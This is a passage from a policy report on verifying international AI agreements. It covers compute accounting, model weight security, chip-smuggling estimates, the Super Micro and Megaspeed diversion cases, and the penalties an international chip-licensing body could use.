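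Accounting for enough chip time to rule out a run is manageable when the run is very large but becomes much harder as the limit falls. At the speed in the example above, 20,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 16 percent of a year's chip time, so the owner could rule out such a run by accounting for slightly more than 84 percent of the year. To rule out a run of 10^24 operations, the owner would have to account for more than 99.8 percent, and ordinary gaps in the records could make that impossible.

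The same study suggests restricting how groups of chips communicate. During training, chips constantly exchange large updates to the model's weights, whereas a model that answers questions sends out only text. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but limit the group to a slow connection to the outside.

For example, a full set of corrections for a model with a trillion weights might take up two terabytes. Sending it at one megabyte per second would take about 23 days, while text answers would pass easily. Developers could reduce this difference in data volume by compressing the corrections or exchanging them less often. The study also focuses on the first and largest stage of training. Later stages increasingly involve a model practising tasks, which looks much more like ordinary use.

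### Access to models and copied weights

An international body could audit whether the provider of a running model checks its customers' identities and reports its largest customers. It could not easily tell who was using a stolen account or getting access through a foreign subsidiary. The customers' questions would reveal more, but few governments or companies would let an international body read them.

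Checking which model a provider is running is more promising. Some Nvidia chips have a protected mode, called confidential computing, that runs only code both sides have approved. Inspectors could use it to test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the test questions. They would also need to confirm that the provider was serving customers the same model. The UN board thinks some uses are already possible, but doubts that the protection is secure against every government.

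Copying model weights is the hardest kind of transfer to detect because, unlike the theft of a chip, it leaves the original in place. An inspector could account for every registered copy without discovering that someone had made another.

A copied model is also hard to detect when it crosses a border. A connection of 10 gigabits per second could carry Kimi K3, at 2.8 terabytes, in under 40 minutes. If the sender encrypts the file, anyone monitoring the cable can see a large transfer but can't tell whether it is a model, a film archive or a company's backup. Customs officers would have just as much trouble recognising it on a hard drive. Searching for an exact match with the original would also fail, because encryption or a little further training changes the file.

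Inspectors would do better to check the security of whoever holds the weights. They could ask who can open the file, whether any single employee can copy it, and how much data can leave the building. A slow outside connection would also help. At one megabyte per second, the same 2.8 terabytes would take more than a month to leave, giving security staff much more time to notice. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends keeping the weights inside a secure data centre and closely monitoring what happens there.

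Large computing jobs are another clue that a model has been transferred. Someone who steals a leading model and wants to serve it to millions of people needs thousands of chips, which a cloud company or a registry might notice. A group that wants the model for one cyberattack may need only a few dozen chips, so it might go unnoticed.

Inspectors can also interview employees and protect those who report violations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes this approach as likely to be effective for many kinds of claim. Such interviews and reports may be almost the only way to learn that an engineer has passed on know-how.

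An international body could verify that a recipient protects the weights as promised, but not that no other copies exist. It could therefore enforce, to some extent, a licence condition that the model be stored in a secure data centre, but it would have to rely mostly on trust for a ban on copying. Neither condition makes sense for published weights.

### What is ready and what needs years

Physical inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed them. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that BIS or another national agency could add delay checks, return requests and a registry in about a year.

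Most of the other methods in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* need years of research. For instance, inspectors who want to repeat a developer's computing jobs need a data centre that both sides trust with their secrets. The paper estimates that engineers could design and test one kind of tamper-resistant monitoring processor in less than two years and then attach it to existing chips. The processor would check whether a chip was doing the work its owner had declared.

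Other experts are less hopeful. The UN board found that estimates for hardware checks between rival states ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Much of this disagreement probably comes from different assumptions about how strong the opponent is. A delay check that catches a smuggling company may not work against a government that can take a chip apart in a laboratory and extract its key. Avellar and Grunewald's ratings cover state-linked buyers, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that a government with ample resources is leading the deception.

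*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that physical access can often make up for missing technology. If inspectors can enter a data centre, count its chips and install cameras, they depend much less on perfect hardware. If a government refuses visits, verification in effect has to wait for technology that may never work well enough.

### When the verifier is an international body

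BIS can demand records from American exporters and fine foreign resellers, but it needs the host government's cooperation to enter a data centre abroad. Members of an international body could agree in advance to admit its inspectors, as states do under the chemical weapons treaty, but the body would depend on the United States for Nvidia's records and on other governments to impose penalties.

Some governments might also find international inspectors easier to accept. A Malaysian company may dislike sending its chips to an American embassy, and a Chinese company would probably refuse. A regional office staffed by people from many countries would be less provocative. The body could also check data centres inside the United States, which export controls don't cover because nothing has been exported. Buyers might insist on these checks, though Washington would probably resist them.

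Secrets are harder to keep when rivals share an inspectorate. The UN board warns that even basic facts, such as the number and location of chips, can reveal strategic information. A hostile government could use a complete registry to choose which data centres to spy on or bomb. A delay check reveals less, because it can be limited to showing a chip's general location.

Random sampling could also protect secrets. Each government might give the body an encrypted list of its chips and unlock only the entries that inspectors selected. The government could not change the list later without detection, and inspectors would see only 60 of the 20,000 entries. They would still have to trust that the list was complete. For the most sensitive work, the UN board suggests neutral data centres that the parties build and guard together, but they would first have to agree on the site, the guards and the chips.

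Trust in the hardware maker may be the most difficult problem. Under Nvidia's present system, an American company makes the chip, writes the software and runs the servers that measure the delay. BIS has little reason to object to that, but China could suspect the company of falsifying results or of hiding a way to spy on the chips or shut them down. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in a chip made for the Chinese market, and Nvidia denied that there were any. Washington would be just as suspicious of a location reported by a Huawei chip.

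The body could run its own servers and let experts from several countries examine the software and hardware for backdoors, as the UN board proposes. It could also attach separate meters to measure the chips' power use and data exchange. The meters would depend less on the chipmaker, though they could not show exactly what the chips were computing. But someone has to make the meters too, and a rival government would want to inspect them. Counting chips in person avoids much of this dispute, so an international body would probably need physical inspections long after BIS could rely mainly on signals.

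## How the body could be circumvented and what enforcement would take

Any system for approving chip sales gives some people a reason to get around it. The American export controls have been in force since October 2022, long enough to show how people evade them. Almost all the evidence concerns chips bound for China, and most of it comes from prosecutors and journalists.

### How many chips reached China

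There is no count of smuggled chips, but three groups have estimated the number. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI computing power but only 3 percent of the world's. It is also three quarters of what Huawei will make in 2026.

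Epoch AI estimated the size of the smuggling trade in two ways. The first estimate starts from known cases. Indictments and news reports allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents left lawful channels or went missing. Epoch AI lowers this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumes, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, that between 10 and 80 percent of the trade has been discovered, with 25 percent as the middle guess.

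A simplified calculation shows how much the total depends on that guess. If half of the 300,000 arrived, and those 150,000 were a quarter of the trade, the total would be 600,000. If they were 80 percent of the trade, the total would be under 190,000, and if they were 10 percent, it would be 1.5 million.

The second estimate starts from the grey market in China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each handles in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gives a median of 700,000, compared with 530,000 for the first method. The published figure combines the two estimates and gives more weight to the known cases.

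For an earlier estimate, researchers at CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, later extended the CNAS figures through 2025.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents, with 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
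| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The three estimates agree fairly well, but this is weaker support than agreement between independent estimates would be, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method.

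Customs records provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips, though two countries' trade figures often differ for reasons unrelated to smuggling.

### The Super Micro case

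In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro, a US server maker, with conspiring to divert its servers to China. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, had a company in Southeast Asia order the servers in its own name. Super Micro allegedly shipped the servers to that company through Taiwan, and a logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent many of them on to China.

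The buyer ordered about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

Super Micro's compliance staff audited the buyer that August, after the real servers had gone. The defendants allegedly filled the warehouse with thousands of nonworking dummy servers. They used some again for a Commerce Department inspection, which *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates to December 2025. Ting-Wei Sun, a broker, and a colleague allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them onto the dummies, while surveillance cameras filmed them. According to Avellar and Grunewald, one defendant also posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during the inspection.

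Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, according to *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, Reuters, 2026). Liaw denies the charges, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Even a perfect inspection in August would have come three months after the $510 million shipments.

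### Megaspeed and Nvidia

The other large case, involving the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, is much less settled. By late 2025 Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI. When Nvidia catalogued Megaspeed's equipment, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. There may be an innocent explanation for some or all of the other 50,000, but nobody has publicly established where they are. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed.

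The *Financial Times* reported that customers in China had wanted an offshore company to get them around the controls, and that a network of firms linked to Megaspeed's chief executive, Alice Huang, helped smuggle chips through Southeast Asia. The *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials suspected her of being a Chinese spy. *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia as questions swirl about Megaspeed* (2026) summarises both reports. Megaspeed says that Alice Huang left in August 2025 and that its business is legitimate. Beijing calls the spying claim a smear, and she has not commented on it.

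In the Department of Justice's account (2026), the Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity through its own monitoring and began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. The Commerce Department asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents inspected the company together with Singaporean police and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. No charges against Nvidia or Megaspeed had been reported as of November 11, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

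On November 23, hours after Huang's return, BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Sending them any item covered by US export rules now requires a licence, which BIS will refuse by default. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS did not say in the rule that any diversion took place.

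### Front companies and rented chips

Smaller cases follow a similar pattern. In August 2025, prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two Chinese nationals with sending Nvidia chips to China for almost three years through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. On October 1, 2026, US authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business, who allegedly used false end-user papers to send more than $300 million worth of servers to China through the same two countries. *5G CATS* (2026), a technical paper on tracking chips, notes that investigators built these cases from shipping and payment records, months or years after the chips had left.

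A Chinese company can use chips abroad instead of smuggling them into China. According to Fortune (2025), the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of training data. They planned to train AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres and take the finished models home. On an earlier trip, their company had signed the rental agreement through a subsidiary in Singapore. Tom's Hardware explains that when Singapore tightened its controls, the Malaysian data centre asked the customer to register a company in Malaysia instead.

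Journalists uncovered this arrangement, and Malaysia's government then said it was checking the reports. US rules generally allowed such rentals as long as the customer was not on a sanctions list and avoided certain uses, so Epoch AI leaves them out of its smuggling estimate. Since November 2026, chips for data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale have needed a US licence, but a locally registered customer with hidden owners could still evade this requirement.

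### Routes that a neutral body would narrow

A neutral body would help most when the evidence is spread across several countries. The Super Micro servers passed through at least four jurisdictions, and no single customs service saw the whole journey. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the Megaspeed chips had gone through Singapore to other countries, and "obviously we cannot investigate all that's happening in these countries". The US government has tried to fill the gap by asking transit states for help. In 2025 it asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, according to Malaysia's trade minister, quoted in Fortune (2025).

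A clearinghouse could do some of the enforcement by comparing trade records. Its staff would have seen the gap between Malaysian exports and Chinese imports within months, and a licensing body could have stopped approving Malaysian orders until someone explained it. But the gap is visible only because Chinese customs recorded the servers when they arrived. Importers had little reason to hide them, since the trade is legal in China. If suppliers started going to prison because of those records, importers would soon describe the servers as something else.

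The body could also add up what one customer rents from cloud companies in several countries, if members kept honest registers of who owns each company. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched public records and still found Megaspeed's ownership opaque.

Buyers could still get around the body in other ways. Forged documents and dummy servers can deceive an international inspector as easily as an American one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that buyers can also pool chips below the performance threshold, and an international licence based on the same threshold would miss those chips too. A chip licence also would not affect models that are already public.

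### Routes that it would create

Companies could avoid the body's rules by putting data centres in countries that haven't joined, much as shipowners register vessels in countries with light rules. Such a country could advertise that its cloud companies don't have to report to anyone. It would still need chips, so this would work only for countries that already have many, can make them or can smuggle them in.

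A government that wants data centres has a reason to approve them leniently. Today an American official who distrusts a Malaysian buyer can refuse the sale. If supplier countries relaxed their own checks for certified countries, as buyers would ask them to, a careless certificate would let through more chips than the present system does. The body could withdraw the certificate, but that would also punish the country's honest buyers, so it would probably hesitate for years.

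**Split orders.** Buyers can go unnoticed under any threshold by keeping each order below it. One order in Epoch AI's database, worth $120 million, was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit from Nvidia's staff. A broker who wanted to avoid such a visit would place smaller orders. Under the November rule's threshold of roughly 760 H100s, a buyer who wanted 20,000 could spread them over 27 companies. An international register would probably catch this more often than a national one, because it would include every supplier's sales, but again only if it recorded the companies' real owners.

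**Pressure on staff.** An order of 20,000 chips at $40,000 each is worth $800 million, far more than any official on the body's staff will earn, so bribery is the obvious risk, as Iraq showed under the oil-for-food programme. Powerful companies and governments also have subtler methods. The *New York Times* reported that the Commerce Department's investigation of Megaspeed ended after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the investigators and told them that senior officials had agreed to this. Commerce officials replied that the senior officials had neither told investigators to share information with Nvidia nor interfered in the case. *Megaspeed Case: US Turns to Criminal Investigation* (2026), a Chinese-language report by Huang Chun-kai, gives both accounts. Whichever is right, the staff of an international body would face similar pressure from several governments and would have no national police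 to protect them. The body could adopt the joint signatures and permanent log that Gomes suggests, and also assign cases at random.

### Who could punish

The body could investigate and accuse, but it would have no police, courts or prisons. Others would have to impose penalties, and they have four main ways to do so.

Suspending supply is the fastest form of enforcement, because it needs no trial and a supplier can do it alone. Nvidia cut off Megaspeed 17 months before BIS blacklisted it. A registry would let every supplier act on the same day, so the buyer could not turn to another. But chips already delivered keep working, and the people behind a suspended company can set up a new one. Suspended companies would also need a quick way to appeal, because the body will sometimes be wrong and suspending a cloud company would hurt its innocent customers.

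Trade limits on non-members are meant to pressure governments to join by making it expensive to stay out. The chemical weapons treaty used such limits, and the MIRI Technical Governance Team would go further by banning imports of AI services developed in non-member states. These measures would do little to stop a smuggler in a member state, and most of the known smuggling routes run through countries that would probably join.

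National criminal law is the only one of the four that can imprison people. Liaw, Chang and Sun face a maximum of 20 years on the most serious charge. The Justice Department reports charges against 17 people in six semiconductor-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. American law also covers foreigners who resell the chips, as Avellar and Grunewald explain. BIS can fine them on its own authority, but an arrest abroad requires extradition. Nvidia and the server makers are liable for a reseller's actions only if they know of the plan, but they may not deliberately ignore warning signs.

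A treaty could improve on this by requiring every member to make diversion a crime and to prosecute or extradite suspects, as the 1970 convention on aircraft hijacking does for hijacking. China would have to change the most, because it would have to outlaw a trade it now permits. It has no reason to do so while the controls are aimed at it, and would need lawful access to chips in return.

Referral to the UN Security Council is the heaviest penalty, because the Council's sanctions bind every UN member. It is also the least reliable, because the United States, China and Russia can each veto sanctions against a state or group they protect. None of them vetoed sanctions on North Korea after its first nuclear test in 2006, and the Council imposed them within a week. But North Korea kept its weapons, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

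### What a registry does to a smuggler's profit

How well these penalties deter smuggling depends on how often smugglers are punished. Suppose a smuggler buys servers for $100 million and spends $20 million on shell companies, shipping and bribes. Epoch AI puts resale prices at up to 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price, so suppose the servers sell for $170 million, for a profit of $50 million. If the authorities punish the smuggler, they seize the servers or the proceeds and impose an $80 million fine. Together with the $120 million already spent, the smuggler loses $200 million.

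Suppose also that investigators discover 25 percent of such schemes (Epoch AI's middle guess for the share of smuggled computing power that is discovered) and punish the smuggler in 40 percent of those. The chance of punishment is then 0.25 × 0.40, or 10 percent. On average, the smuggler earns 0.9 × $50 million − 0.1 × $200 million, which is $25 million.

A shared registry would make schemes more likely to be discovered, because a missing chip leaves a gap in the record. It would also make discovered schemes more likely to be punished, because the record shows who last held the chip. If the chance of discovery rose to 50 percent and the chance of punishment after discovery rose to 60 percent, the overall chance of punishment would be 30 percent.

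| | No shared registry | Shared registry |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of discovery | 25% | 50% |
| Chance of punishment once discovered | 40% | 60% |
| Overall chance of punishment | 10% | 30% |
| Average result if servers sell for 1.7 times their cost | $25 million profit | $25 million loss |
| Average result if they sell for 3 times their cost | $142 million profit | $66 million profit |

All the figures except the 25 percent and the range of resale prices are illustrative, but with other numbers, raising the fine would still be a poor substitute for raising the chance of punishment. Without the registry, the total loss would have to reach $450 million to wipe out the average profit, and a shell company with empty accounts would never pay that.

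If the registry deterred most smugglers, chips in China would become scarcer and their price would rise. In this example, smuggling becomes profitable again when chips sell for about 2.1 times their purchase price, and some of the chips in the Megaspeed case allegedly sold for several times their original price. So the registry would usefully reduce the trade and make it more expensive, but it would not end smuggling while buyers are desperate. A financial loss would hardly deter an intelligence service that wanted chips.

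### Could a coalition manage without everyone?

Staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted the treaty to prevent superintelligence. In an essay on it, MIRI's Technical Governance Team argues that the treaty could work without every state joining if a coalition controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing.

The argument is that, because the chip supply chain is narrow, it would be "virtually impossible" for outsiders to make the best chips if the United States, China and their close allies were all members. Chips that outsiders already own would break down or become obsolete. Inspectors would be monitoring members' chips, so outsiders could not rent them for forbidden training.

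The only remaining way to progress would be through people and ideas, so members would forbid their citizens and companies to fund, teach, equip or join banned research anywhere in the world. A researcher who moved to a non-member state to continue the work would risk arrest. Members would share intelligence, protect whistleblowers and give them asylum, and allow inspections within 24 hours of a credible concern. If a state still seemed to be building superintelligence, members would first impose sanctions, then disrupt the project with cyberattacks, and finally seize, disable or destroy its hardware. They would also offer non-members incentives to join, such as technical help and time on the coalition's computers.

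MIRI's team concedes that one reckless project outside the coalition could undo everyone else's restraint, and that the first members would bear most of the cost of monitoring the rest. It also concedes that member governments might secretly move research to a non-member, and that a few emigrating experts could greatly help a rival programme. Research outside the coalition would also reduce the number of chips that a dangerous model needs, though the team thinks a country with few chips would take many years to erase the coalition's advantage this way.

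The most important assumption is that China joins. A coalition of supplier states without China already exists in practice, and the smuggling estimates measure how well it works. The draft treaty would put every cluster of more than 16 H100s under supervision. The 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled would be enough for about 41,000 clusters of 16. If China joined, most of that trade would lose its customers, which would reduce smuggling more than inspections could. The argument for partial membership is therefore stronger than it first sounds, but it depends on both of the governments that are hardest to persuade having signed.

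Its enforcement plan is also more dangerous than an ordinary licensing system needs. A state that never joined has broken no promise, and would probably treat the destruction of its data centre as an act of war. MIRI's team accepts this risk because it believes that superintelligence could kill everyone. A government that wants chip licences to limit cyberattacks would not accept it, and would not need to, because a licensing body with ordinary aims can tolerate some leakage, as customs services do.

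The team cites North Korea as an example of how the world can respond to a state that develops forbidden technology. But the sanctions came after North Korea had the bomb and did not make it disarm, so the example supports the critics at least as much.

### When the violator is a supplier state

Suppose the body refuses to let an American company sell 20,000 chips to a Gulf data centre, but the US government allows the sale. Suspending chip supplies to the United States would make little sense, because American companies design the chips. American prosecutors will not charge a company for a sale their own government approved, and the United States can veto any Security Council resolution.

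The other suppliers could still respond, because no country makes an advanced chip alone. Taiwan could delay chips, South Korea could delay memory, and the Netherlands could delay maintenance of chipmaking machines. But Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence and are unlikely to risk that over a data centre in another country. China could limit its exports of critical minerals, as it has done in trade disputes, but it would choose when and why to do so regardless of the body's decisions.

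If China were the violator, the response would be stronger, because America's allies control memory and machines that Chinese chipmakers need. But the allies already withhold most of these, so the body could threaten China effectively only after its members had restored some access and given China something to lose.

The body could at least make retaliation orderly, as the World Trade Organization does in trade disputes. WTO judges decide who broke the rules and how much the injured country may retaliate. This system restrained large countries for about two decades, until the United States blocked new appointments to the appeals court, which stopped working in December 2019. A licensing body would be safer if no single member could block appointments or the budget, though a supplier could still leave. MIRI's draft would require a departing state to help neutralise its supervised chips over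 12 months, but it is difficult to see who would make the United States do that.

Supplier states are more likely to violate the rules by neglect than by defiance. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, for example, apparently failed to enforce its own rule on the foreign branches of Chinese companies. Under a treaty, the body's inspectors would have had to report that the United States was letting too many chips reach China. China would have had a seat on the board that received the report, and neither government would have been eager to act on it.
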